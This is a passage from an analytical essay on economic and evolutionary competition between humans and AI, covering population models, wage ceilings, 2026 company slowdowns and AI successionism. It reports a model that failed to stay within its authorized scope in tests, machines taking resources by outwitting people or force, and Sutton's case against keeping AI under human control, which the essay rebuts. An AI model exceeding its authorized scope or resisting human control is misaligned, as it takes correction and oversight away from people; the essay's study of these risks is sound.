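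People who left their skills to machines could lose them even without an epidemic like the one that led the Greenland Inuit to lose theirs. Genetic change would be much slower. In *Pan-Evo*, the evolutionary biologist Sherwin (2024) considers whether natural selection might reduce human brain functions that AI had taken over, since large brains use a lot of energy and make birth dangerous. He thinks this could take thousands of generations.

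On both accounts, AI would not starve people merely by being better at what they do, because knowledge isn't used up when someone else acquires it. For example, a machine that learned to hunt seals would take nothing from the Netsilik until it started catching them.

### Tasks and resources

According to *Scaling the human niche* (2025), the ecologist Eugene Odum described an organism's niche as its "profession" and its habitat as its "address". AI could compete with people for either. If an AI system wrote all the world's advertising from a single data centre, copywriters would lose their jobs. The world could still grow as much food as before, but the copywriters would have trouble paying for it. A system that did no human job but covered a quarter of the world's farmland with solar panels would make food scarce without putting anyone out of work.

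*Labor Market Challenges in the Age of AI* (2024), a set of slides from the Joint Vienna Institute, separates things that producers can make more of, such as computers and robots, from things they cannot, such as land, energy and raw materials. Energy is less clearly fixed than this suggests, because people can keep building power stations for a long time before they run out of sites. Land is the clearest case of a fixed supply. A solar panel turns roughly a fifth of the sunlight it receives into electricity, whereas a wheat field turns well under 1% into food. A sunny field could therefore be worth more to the owner of a data centre than to a farmer.

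### How much competition humans could bear

Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra proposed the standard equations for competition between two populations in the 1920s. With H for the number of humans and A for the amount of AI, the equations are

dH/dt = r<sub>H</sub> × H × (1 − (H + aA)/K<sub>H</sub>)

dA/dt = r<sub>A</sub> × A × (1 − (A + bH)/K<sub>A</sub>)

The left-hand sides are the rates at which the two populations change. The other symbols mean the following:

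- r<sub>H</sub> and r<sub>A</sub> are the rates at which humans and AI would grow if they had unlimited room.
- K<sub>H</sub> and K<sub>A</sub> are capacities, the largest populations that the environment could support if the other were absent.
- a is the burden that one unit of AI places on humans, compared with the burden of one more unit of humans.
- b is the burden that one unit of humans places on AI, compared with one more unit of AI.

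Suppose the environment could support 10 units of humans alone or 100 units of AI alone, where a unit is a billion people or the amount of AI that uses as much energy as a billion people. If humans became rare, AI would be near its capacity of 100 units. Human numbers would then recover only if 100 × a was less than 10, where a is the burden that a unit of AI places on people, as a fraction of the burden from another unit of people. So a would have to be below 0.1.

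AI could recover from low numbers as long as b was below 10, so it is in much less danger. *Introductory Lectures on Stochastic Population Systems* (2017) combines the two requirements into a single condition for stable coexistence, which in these symbols is 1/b > K<sub>H</sub>/K<sub>A</sub> > a. The next table shows where the populations settle if b is 1.

| Burden of AI on humans (a) | Humans | AI |
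| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10 | 90 |
| 0.02 | 8.2 | 91.8 |
| 0.05 | 5.3 | 94.7 |
| 0.09 | 1.1 | 98.9 |
| 0.10 or more | 0 | 100 |

Coexistence in this sense can still be a disaster for humans. If a is 0.05, the two populations coexist stably, but the human population is only about half what it would be without AI. Ecologists distinguish a species' fundamental niche, all the conditions in which it could live, from its realized niche, the part its competitors leave to it. AI could shrink the human realized niche to almost nothing without changing the fundamental one.

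Above the threshold, humans die out even if nobody attacks them, though the decline may be slow. If the human population could grow by 2% a year in ideal conditions and a were 0.2, a small human population would shrink by about 2% a year and halve roughly every 35 years.

The forecast therefore depends heavily on a. According to *Evolution equations with applications to population dynamics* (2021), if one population lives on a subset of the other's resources, the burden on it is at least 1. An AI population that could use everything people use, and much else, would then exceed the threshold tenfold. But this assumes that each unit of AI takes at least as much of the shared resource as a unit of people does. If AI drew 95% of its energy from deserts and the open sea, its burden on people might be nearer 0.05. Rivals can also burden each other by getting in the way, so a fence around a data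 centre counts as a burden even if the machines inside use nothing that people want.

Exclusion also takes time, and a changing environment can interrupt it. In *Competitive Exclusion in an Artificial Foraging Ecosystem* (2022), simulation runs with identical settings but different random numbers ranged from extinction within one season to coexistence for more than a million generations. Computing changes much faster than human populations do, so humans and AI might never settle at the numbers in the table, which makes the outcome harder to predict but doesn't favour people.

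The equations also leave out anything useful that AI does. AI that doubled harvests would raise the number of people the land could support, and *a* would then be negative. The competition model fits best where AI takes resources and gives people little in return, as the self-directed AI does in Lo and Zhao's model.

### Whether machines would live elsewhere

The hope in Scientific American that machines might leave the Earth to people is an example of niche partitioning, in which competitors coexist by using different resources or places. Sherwin supports this hope by noting that water and oxygen, which humans need, damage machines, and that manufacturers can build machines to withstand far more heat, cold and radiation than people can. Conditions that suit machines better are therefore scarce on Earth but common on the Moon and Mars. He concludes that competition could be slight if AI is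 intelligent enough to pursue its own best interests.

This argument compares how well machines would last in different places, but whoever chose the site would also compare costs. Keeping damp out of a building costs far less than sending a data centre to the Moon. The chip factories, repair crews and customers are also all on Earth. An intelligent machine would take this into account, so it might well stay here for a long time before moving.

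Even a nearly complete separation might not protect people. If 95 of the 100 units of AI in the example left the Earth, and each of the remaining five burdened people as much as one unit of people does, the human population would still fall from 10 units to 5.

### Neanderthals and gorillas

People who expect AI to displace humans often compare humans with Neanderthals or gorillas. Neanderthals lived in Eurasia before modern humans arrived, hunted many of the same animals and disappeared about 40,000 years ago. Boyd and colleagues note that earlier humans, including Neanderthals, never spread beyond Africa and the temperate parts of southern Eurasia, whereas modern humans reached the Arctic Ocean. This fits the idea that modern humans outcompeted Neanderthals because they had better tools and more knowledge. But researchers still disagree about why Neanderthals disappeared, and the two populations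 interbred.

Even if competition alone explained the Neanderthals' disappearance, their case would be a poor guide to AI, because software doesn't eat the food humans do. Neanderthals and modern humans ate the same food and needed the same shelter, so each group competed with the other about as much as with its own members.

Gorillas are a better comparison, because people endanger them without wanting the leaves, stems and fruit they mostly eat. People clear the gorillas' forests for farms and mines, hunt them and infect them with diseases. Their different diet has therefore given them little protection from people who want their land. Mountain gorillas have become more numerous in recent decades, largely because people guard them.

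The gorilla comparison fails because people have powers that gorillas lack. People can choose which AI systems are copied, whereas gorillas never decided which humans would reproduce. People also own land, power stations and the AI itself, and they can trade. Gorillas don't legally own their forests and have nothing to offer a mining company in exchange for leaving.

### Trade between unequal partners

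Trade is the economic form of niche partitioning. Each side specializes, and both can gain even if one is better at everything. The gains depend on opportunity cost, which is what a producer gives up by doing one task instead of another. The producer with the lower opportunity cost for a task has a comparative advantage in it. In the following example, AI is better than a person at both tasks.

| | Reports in an hour | Consultations in an hour | Reports given up for one consultation |
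| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| Person | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Ten people and one AI system each have an hour, and ten clients need a consultation. If the AI sees the clients, the people can write ten reports in total. If the people see the clients, the AI can write 100 reports, which is 90 more for the same number of consultations. If the AI's owner trades five reports for each consultation, each person gets five reports for an hour's work instead of one. The owner gives up five reports per consultation instead of the ten the AI could have written in the time it takes to do one.

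The economist Noah Smith based a hopeful argument on this principle. In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024), he argues that even AI that is better at everything has to leave some things undone, because an hour of computing spent on consultations can't also be spent on reports, however little the electricity costs. He is responding to people who build AI, who he says are sure it will put many others out of work because they look for things that people would pay for and try to get AI to do them. When he republished the piece two years later, he stressed that he had called a future of well-paid human jobs possible, not certain.

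Smith's argument depends on a limit that applies to AI but not to people, such as a shortage of chips. If the limit is land or energy, which people also need, AI may outbid them for it. *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*, a reply to Smith, objects that the theory rests on simplifying assumptions that fail when AI is very strong.

Comparative advantage is also less reassuring than it seems. *Why I’m Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage* points out that the principle implies some human work will remain valuable, but implies nothing about wages, the number of jobs or who receives the gains.

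### The ceiling on wages

If computing costs $30 an hour in the example, a six-minute AI consultation costs $3. Clients will not keep paying a person more than $3 for the same service. A person needs an hour to provide it, so the wage for that work cannot stay above $3 an hour.

Suppose that food, housing and other necessities cost $40 a day. Someone who works eight hours a day must earn $5 an hour to pay for them. If she earns $3 an hour, she makes only $24. She still gains from every trade, but she would have to work more than 13 hours a day to pay for her necessities. Something similar happened to horses when tractors spread. A horse could still pull a plough, but its work was worth less than the cost of its feed.

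Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, derives such a ceiling for a whole economy. He assumes that people learn how to do every kind of valuable work with computing, at some finite cost, and that computing grows without limit. He calls this knowledge artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, commend him for defining AGI in economic terms. In the long run, workers who compete directly with AI earn

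wage = A × c

where c is the computing needed to replace an hour of the work and A is the value of what one unit of computing can produce. In the example, c is a tenth of an hour of computing and A is $30.

Restrepo explains why comparative advantage would not lead AI to leave consultations to people for ever. If AI wrote only reports, growth in computing would produce more and more reports while the number of consultations stayed the same. If the economy needed both to grow, consultations would become so valuable that it would be worth using some computing on them. He notes that the theory doesn't require both partners to specialize, and that a large enough partner produces both goods and sets their relative price. Once AI does some of the consultations, their price settles at the cost of the computing needed to do them.

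Restrepo calls work "bottleneck" work if the economy cannot grow indefinitely without more of it, and suggests food production, energy and science as examples. In his model, all bottleneck work eventually gets automated, though people may still do some of it alongside AI. Other work, which might include hospitality, crafts and live performance, is "supplementary", and some of it may stay entirely human. People keep these jobs because there are already so many workers that replacing them isn't worth the computing. The jobs would not pay more than the cost of the computing needed to replace the workers, because otherwise someone would automate them.

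As computing grows, workers' share of national income falls towards zero, but their pay doesn't have to fall. If wages made up only 1% of an economy that produced $1 million per person a year, they would still average $10,000 per person.

Restrepo compares the computing power of brains and computers. A brain performs an estimated 10<sup>16</sup> to 10<sup>18</sup> operations a second, and all the world's computers together perform about 10<sup>21</sup> at their peak. Even by the lower estimate, eight billion brains perform about 80,000 times as many operations as the computers. But the brain may be a poor guide to how much computing it takes to replace a worker. A phone can beat any human chess player while using far less computing than a brain is thought to need. Wages could therefore face downward pressure long before computers matched brains in total computing power.

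People might have little warning. Restrepo finds that if a shortage of computing holds automation back, total wages rise gradually, although workers whose tasks AI is taking over see their pay fall for a time. If computing is plentiful and developers lack only the right algorithms, each breakthrough can suddenly cut some workers' pay. Meanwhile, workers whose tasks AI cannot yet do might earn very high wages, which would make the economy look healthier than it was for many people.

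### When land and energy run short

Restrepo also finds that total wages would be higher after AGI than before it. He imagines a small group of workers who withdraw to a zone without AGI, where they could produce what they used to and earn their old wages. In a competitive economy, moving them there cannot raise total output, so they must produce at least as much outside the zone, and their wages outside must be at least as high. If this holds, workers as a group cannot fall from a living wage to a starvation wage, though some could still lose a great deal.

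The argument assumes that computing and human skill are the only scarce resources. People in the zone would also need land and energy, and Restrepo accepts that they would have to compete for these with the economy outside. For example, a tenant farmer might grow food worth $4,000 a year on a field she rents for $1,500. If the owner of a solar farm offers $5,000 for the field, she cannot match the offer even with her whole harvest. If she owns the field, she can take the $5,000 and buy food with it, as long as the loss of many such fields has not made food too expensive.

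Restrepo replies that AGI would help people produce more energy and make more land usable. He adds that wages and rents together would still rise, and that "we own these other factors just as we own labor". Humanity as a whole does own them, but a minority of people own most land and power stations, so an average gain would not help a tenant who had lost her field to feed herself.

The economist Korinek (2018), in *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy*, sees the scarcity of shared resources as the main danger. He treats both humans and machines as entities that use resources to maintain themselves and multiply, and that supply labour. In *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents*, from the Darden School of Business, he explains that humans consume food and machines consume electricity, but that "the basic economic function is the same". What they produce depends on their labour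 and on something in fixed supply, such as land. Keeping more machines leaves less for people if the machines are unproductive, but can support more people if the machines add more than they use.

With a fixed amount of land, both can be true, one after the other. In the following invented example, each machine needs two units of goods for upkeep, and each additional million machines adds less output than the million before.

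| Machines (millions) | Output they add (millions of units) | Upkeep (millions of units) | Change in what is left for people (millions of units) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5 | 2 | +3 |
| 2 | 8 | 4 | +4 |
| 3 | 9 | 6 | +3 |
| 4 | 9.5 | 8 | +1.5 |
| 5 | 9.5 | 10 | −0.5 |

People do best with two million machines, and with five million they are worse off than with none. A market would not necessarily produce five million, because each machine in the third million adds only one unit and needs two for upkeep. The number of machines could grow past two million only if something else paid for the extra ones, for example if machines owned the land and spent the rent on building more machines.

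Korinek expects the outcome to depend on who controls the resources. Machines might start with property of their own and accumulate more by being more productive than people or saving more of their income. Suppose wealth earns 6% a year, people spend half of their earnings from it and reinvest the rest, and machines reinvest everything. If machines started with 1% of all wealth, they would own about 4% after 50 years and about 43% after 150. For this to happen, the law would have to let machines own property, or companies would have to reinvest on the machines' behalf without paying the companies' owners.

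Machines could also obtain resources outside the market, by outwitting people or by force. Korinek gives the example of computer viruses, which absorb resources without consciousness or a soul. He thinks an economy made up only of machines is possible, and that most people could fall below subsistence as machines took a growing share of scarce resources. He calls this a Malthusian race, after the economist Thomas Malthus, who argued that populations grow until they reach the limits of their food supply. Scientific American similarly observes that most organisms in nature live close to the edge of survival.

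Korinek showed that such an economy is conceivable, but not that it is coming. He pointed to the rising cost of programmers and of land in Silicon Valley as possible early signs. His theory predicts both, but ordinary growth in the technology industry would also have raised these costs.

### What could still support people

A shortage of computing would raise the ceiling on wages. If demand for AI to search for new medicines raised the price of computing from $30 to $100 an hour, the six minutes needed for a consultation would cost $10, and a person could earn up to $10 for providing one. This is the strongest form of Smith's argument. But high prices would also lead companies to build more computers, so the shortage would last only if something prevented this.

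A shortage of chips protects workers, but a shortage of energy can leave them unable to live on their wages even as it raises their pay. Suppose that energy and land make up half the cost of the $3 consultation and four fifths of the $5 that a person needs. If their price doubles, the ceiling on wages rises from $3 to $4.50, but the cost of living rises from $5 to $9. If the other half of the computing cost, such as chips, triples instead, the ceiling rises to $6 and the cost of living stays at $5, so people could live on their wages.

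Some customers might also want a provider who is human. Restrepo assumes that enough computing could make up for any lack of a "human touch". He imagines an AI therapist that knows its patient perfectly and never gets tired, and asks whether anyone would still insist on a human one. Many people might not. But his reasoning doesn't apply when customers are paying specifically for a human to do the work. Chess programs have been stronger than the best players for decades, yet people still prefer to watch human champions. No amount of computing can replace such work, so the ceiling doesn't apply to it. How many people could make a living this way would depend on how much others had to spend and whether they chose to spend it on one another.

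Ownership could make up for low wages. The worker who earns $24 a day and needs $40 could live if her share of a data centre paid her $16. But many people own almost nothing. A Scientific American article predicts that companies owned by humans and run by machines will make their owners rich, while people without such control become unemployed and poor. Restrepo suggests treating computing as a public resource, like land, and sharing the returns.

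A government could also tax the owners and pay the $16 directly. This becomes easier as the economy grows. If output were $160 a day per person, even paying everyone would take 10% of output, and at $1,600 it would take 1%. Korinek lists such a subsistence income among his proposals and notes that technology might reduce the amount needed. Kulveit and colleagues warn that people would depend on a government that no longer needed them.

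Korinek also proposes steering technological progress and creating a "human reservation", in which people would have restricted property rights. He doesn't spell out the restrictions, but one version would set aside farmland, water and energy that people could use but not sell. In the competition equations, this would remove AI's burden on people within the reserve. If the reserve could support 4 of the original 10 units of humans, the human population would not fall below 4, however much AI there was outside. Mountain gorillas live under a similar arrangement, which works only as long as people outside respect the boundary.

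## Whether people could stop the competition, and whether they should

A land reserve for people, a tax on the owners of AI and a rule that a person must approve important decisions all require somebody to give up an advantage. These measures last only if rivals give up the same advantage or cannot use it to win. Every version of the competition argument therefore depends on the fifth premise, that nobody can stop the competition. Hendrycks's careful developers lose because careless ones carry on, and the firm that keeps its human approvers loses business because another firm has dropped them. An authority that could enforce rules on all developers and firms could influence which AI systems spread, though it would not end variation or inheritance among them.

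### Bostrom's case for a single authority

In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked what unrestrained evolution would do to software minds that can copy and edit themselves. Minds that only worked and multiplied would gradually take over from those that spent part of their time on things people value for their own sake, such as friendship, humour and art. In a bleaker version, minds hand one mental function after another to specialized programs that perform it better, until the economy contains much intelligent activity but nobody who experiences anything.

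Evolution produced humour and play, but it may not preserve them in software minds. Bostrom suggested that such behaviour may have spread partly because it displays abilities that are hard to fake. A good joke, for example, shows a quick mind. Software minds might prove their abilities more easily, such as by letting an auditor inspect them, and would then gain nothing from the display.

A small difference in growth would be enough for one kind of mind to displace another. Suppose half of an economy belongs to minds that take some leisure and grow by 4% a year, and half to minds that never rest and grow by 5%. After 100 years the leisured minds would own about 28% of the economy, and after 500 years less than 1%. A government could prevent this by taxing the tireless minds until they also grew by 4%, but it would have to tax them everywhere. If a tax haven held 1% of the economy at the start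 and grew by 5% while everyone else grew by 4%, it would hold about 55% after 500 years.

This is why Bostrom thought that, under some conditions, only a global policy could work. He used the term "singleton" for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. It could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a dominant AI or a set of effectively enforced norms. In *What is a singleton?*, Bostrom (2006) argued that a good singleton would solve coordination problems that many independent powers may not be able to. He accepted that a singleton could also be bad or neutral.

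The main objection to a world government is that it might be a bad one. People under a bad government can sometimes flee to another country, and a badly governed country may fall behind its neighbours and have to reform. A world government would have no neighbours. If it also used AI for policing, it would not need to worry about soldiers refusing orders. Much more modest proposals have met a similar objection. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), the entrepreneur Brivael Le Pogam complained that a plan to let regulators halt dangerous AI covered the alignment of AI at length but not that of the regulators.

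A narrower authority might be enough. The tax haven example shows that an authority has to reach everybody who could grow large, but it doesn't have to control everything they do. Governments could jointly control the training of the most capable AI and keep separate courts, police forces and armies. Strong defences would also help. If the leisured minds could protect their property against any attack, their share of the growing economy would shrink, but nobody could eliminate them.

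### Selection among a handful of companies

Only a few companies build the most capable AI models, and natural selection is weak in very small populations because luck matters more. The Moran process, a standard model in population genetics, shows how much. At each step one member of the population gets copied, with fitter members more likely to be chosen, and the copy replaces a member picked at random. Eventually every member descends from one original. Applied to companies, the model gives the chance that a practice which starts at one company ends up at all of them:

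| Number of companies | No advantage | 10% advantage | 100% advantage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 20% | 24% | 52% |
| 100 | 1% | 9% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 9% | 50% |

Among 1,000 companies, a practice with a 10% advantage is about 90 times as likely to take over as one with no advantage. Among five, the same advantage raises the chance only from 20% to 24%. With so few developers, one founder's convictions or one lawsuit can matter more than a modest competitive edge. But a large advantage gives a practice about the same chance of taking over in a small population as in a big one.

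The model leaves out foresight. Managers can see what their rivals are doing and copy it, so competition can change how companies behave even if none fails. Each company also trains many variants of its AI models, and selection among those variants can be strong, though the company sets the criteria.

An agreement to slow down is also easier to maintain among fewer companies. If each company independently has a 90% chance of keeping to it, the chance that all of them do is 59% for five companies and 12% for 20.

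Companies can copy caution as well as recklessness. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, calls this a "Race to the Top". He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices attracted them. He reports that those companies almost always become more interested in a practice after a few recruits mention it. His evidence is his own experience, and his company benefits from the story. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic also races to build more powerful AI, which pushes its competitors to do the same. Both effects can be real, and nobody has measured which is larger.

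### What companies did in 2026

A race is easier to stop if each competitor would slow down once it trusted the others to do the same. Suppose a company gets 3 points if it and its rival both slow down, 1 if both race, and 0 if it slows down alone. If racing alone is worth 2, the company should slow down whenever it thinks its rival will probably do so too, and the two companies may need only inspectors who can confirm that both are slowing down. If racing alone is worth 4, the company does better by racing whatever its rival does, and only a penalty for racing of more than 1 point will change that.

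Many people at the leading companies talk as though trust were a large part of the problem. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI research. They wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called for AI's abilities to improve more slowly so that safety work could keep up. The four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, according to Berkowitz's *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026).

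In September OpenAI also paused training and testing of its strongest models to improve their safety and security. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI said the pause had a "real competitive cost" and that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals followed comparable standards. Later that month Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests.

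On 30 November Anthropic announced that it had postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Landymore (2026) adds in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that the company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones. Amodei said no particular security incident prompted the delay.

These decisions count against the strongest form of the fifth premise, that no company can slow down unless its rivals do. But Anthropic had earlier moved in the direction the premise predicts. Semafor reported in February that the company had dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. Google also kept going. Freedom Bunker counts four frontier models in Google's Gemini 4 series between mid-October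 and 18 November.

The delays were also short, though not trivial. According to Freedom Bunker, Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is about half of a three-month lead. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) notes that Anthropic continued smaller-scale research, which will make up for some of the lost time.

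It is too early to tell whether these companies will lose their position by showing restraint. UA.News reports that Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it went public on 19 November, the most any company has raised by going public. Amodei had been calling for a slower pace since September, so investors were evidently willing to fund a company whose head wanted one, though the six-week delay was not yet public. If Anthropic loses customers to Google over the next year and gives up its waiting period, Hendrycks's argument will look much stronger.

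### From voluntary limits to law

Amodei does not think voluntary restraint is enough. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that he presents Anthropic's measures as experiments, not permanent commitments. He wants binding rules because a single company that refused to comply could endanger the public. His proposed law would require embedded evaluators, who are outside inspectors with access similar to an employee's, and would let regulators block the training or release of models that posed an unacceptable risk.

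The law would also make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build later ones, except for safety work. The wait matters because the number of generations limits how far a lineage can evolve. If each model had to help build its own successor, a 90-day wait would allow at most four generations a year, compared with 26 under Anthropic's 14-day rule. Companies could still use older models in the meantime, so the wait would slow the process but not stop it.

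Governments have done much less. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a repost of an Axios article from early December, found no new laws and no real enforcement eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay. On 29 September, leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House in which they agreed to police themselves. The accord recommends steps similar to Amodei's embedded evaluators. Anthropic and OpenAI had already committed to such evaluators, but Mowshowitz writes that neither has given them the full access of an employee, partly because the companies want to protect their intellectual property. If evaluators cannot see everything, each company has less reason to believe that its rivals are keeping their promises.

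Regulation might also protect the companies that ask for it. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", because large companies can afford the fixed cost of compliance and small ones cannot. Amodei would apply the law only to frontier companies, which answers part of the objection, but a growing company would eventually have to pay the same costs. A law that reduced the number of developers would make coordination easier but also concentrate power, which is the singleton problem on a smaller scale.

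Rivalry between states may be the hardest to end. In September the United States and China agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). According to the US Treasury secretary, President Trump and President Xi agreed at a meeting in China in November that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks mentions the agreement. Trump also said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, by contrast, endorsed the British prime minister's call for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI.

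Even a written treaty would need a way to detect cheating. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* reports that Amodei acknowledges this in his first essay, where he says any agreement with an authoritarian government has to deal with the risk that it will secretly break its promises. He considers a complete pause infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first, AI has great benefits, and he thinks people can build it safely. Mowshowitz would like him to say whether he would want a pause that included every relevant country. His answer would show how much he objects to stopping at all, rather than to the difficulty of doing so.

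### The view that AI should succeed humanity

Some people would not want to stop the competition even if they could. The roboticist Hans Moravec argued in *Mind Children* (1988) that intelligent machines would be humanity's descendants in everything except biology. They would inherit people's knowledge and culture, work for people for a while, and then go their own way as humanity faded away. He compared this change to the chemist Graham Cairns-Smith's hypothesis that the first living things were clay crystals, which carbon-based molecules later replaced. Moravec also expected some people to move their minds into machines, so the human line could continue in another form.

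Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award for his work on how machines learn from reward, has made the same case in recent talks. Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025) lists the four claims on which he bases his forecast:

- The world has no consensus about how things should go.
- People will eventually create true intelligence.
- That intelligence will surpass the present human level.
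- Power naturally flows to the most intelligent agents.

In *The future of AI*, a talk abstract, Sutton describes AI as the inevitable next big step in the development of the universe and wants people to meet it with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge* reports that he expects superintelligent agents to take several decades and thinks they will be an "unalloyed good".

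Sutton opposes central control of AI, which he thinks people favour out of fear. BetaKit's *Richard Sutton warns against “centralized control” of AI regulation based on fear* describes his alternative, "decentralized cooperation", in which people or machines pursue different goals to their mutual benefit. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, he also objects to keeping powerful AI under human control, arguing that it would be unethical to treat such systems as slaves.

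Sutton's claim that the world has no consensus is close to the fifth premise, and the events of 2026 give it some support. His claim about power is weaker, because the most intelligent people rarely run governments or own the largest fortunes, and people can withhold power from a system more intelligent than they are. Sutton could answer that people differ very little from each other compared with how much he expects AI to differ from them. Even so, an AI system would gain power only if somebody handed it over or failed to prevent the system from taking it.

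### From fitter to better

Even if all four of Sutton's claims are true and AI systems will spread faster than humans, concluding that people should welcome this requires another premise, such as "whatever spreads faster makes the world better". That premise is false because fitness is only a rate of spread, which doesn't determine whether the result is good. Smallpox, for example, spread through human populations for centuries, and the world improved when people eradicated it.

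Calling AI the next step in evolution or in the development of the universe doesn't help either. Evolution has no built-in direction, so it has no next step that people could help or hinder. The biologist PZ Myers complains in Pharyngula's *Biology don’t care* (2026) that AI advocates use the concepts of evolutionary biology in a "crude, mangled, ignorant way". If AI's succession were inevitable, that would be a reason to prepare for it, and people could still try to postpone it, as they do with death.

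"AI successionism" is the belief that people should hand the world over to AI even if humanity dies out as a result. The statistician Olle Häggström and the journalist Sigal Samuel have both written about it. The philosopher Émile Torres criticizes succession on moral grounds, and in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading* (2026) compares AI that displaces people to an invasive species released on an island. Torres thinks the term is too narrow, because many people in Silicon Valley who reject AI successionism still want "posthumans", radically altered or digitized human beings, to take over from the biological species.

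Some of those people hope that ordinary humans would live on beside their successors. Torres considers this implausible, arguing that humans would be useless to posthumans and would take up resources posthumans could use. This competition argument has the same gap as the others. It works only if posthumans want what people need and care more about using it efficiently than about the people. Torres also counts Sam Altman of OpenAI and Amodei among the supporters of human extinction, which goes well beyond the evidence. Altman has argued that people will have to merge with machines to survive, and Amodei has written that digital minds might someday help humanity overcome its physical limits. Neither statement expresses a wish for humanity to end. Since then, OpenAI has said it would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future.

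### Whether AI lives could be worth having

The successionists' best reply is based on the moral value of AI lives rather than on evolution. AI systems might one day have experiences, relationships and projects of their own, and their lives might go as well as human lives or better. If so, counting those lives for less because the minds are made of silicon would be a prejudice. A future with many such lives could then be very good, even if it contained no humans.

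This supplies the missing moral premise, and nobody can dismiss it outright, because nobody knows whether AI could have experiences. But it supports a weaker conclusion than successionists need. Suppose the choice is between 8 billion people and 800 billion AI minds, each of whose lives would be as good as a human life if the minds had experiences. If there is a 5% chance that they do, the expected number of worthwhile AI lives is 40 billion, five times the number of people. Somebody who simply adds up expected lives would choose the AI minds, but many people would refuse to accept a 95% chance of a future in which nobody experiences anything.

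Even by this method, keeping both populations is better, with an expected total of 48 billion lives. Replacing humanity is better only if making room for people would mean giving up more than a fifth of the AI minds. The method also ignores what people already alive would lose. Parents can be glad that their children surpass them without agreeing to die for it. An AI mind is also not wronged if people decide never to create it.

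Sutton's objection to slavery has a similar limit. If AI systems have experiences, people should not mistreat them, and perhaps should not create them only to serve. This objection might justify legal protection for AI, or a decision not to build such systems, but it does not require people to give up control over their own future, just as abolishing human slavery did not require the former owners to die out.

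Anyone who hopes for a future of happy AI minds also has a reason to worry about competition. Competition favours systems that spread, and Bostrom's tireless workers would spread whether they were happy, miserable or unable to feel anything. If leisure, friendship or consciousness slowed AI systems down, the systems that kept them would be outcompeted. Sutton's decentralized cooperation would not prevent this, because systems that feel nothing can cooperate too.
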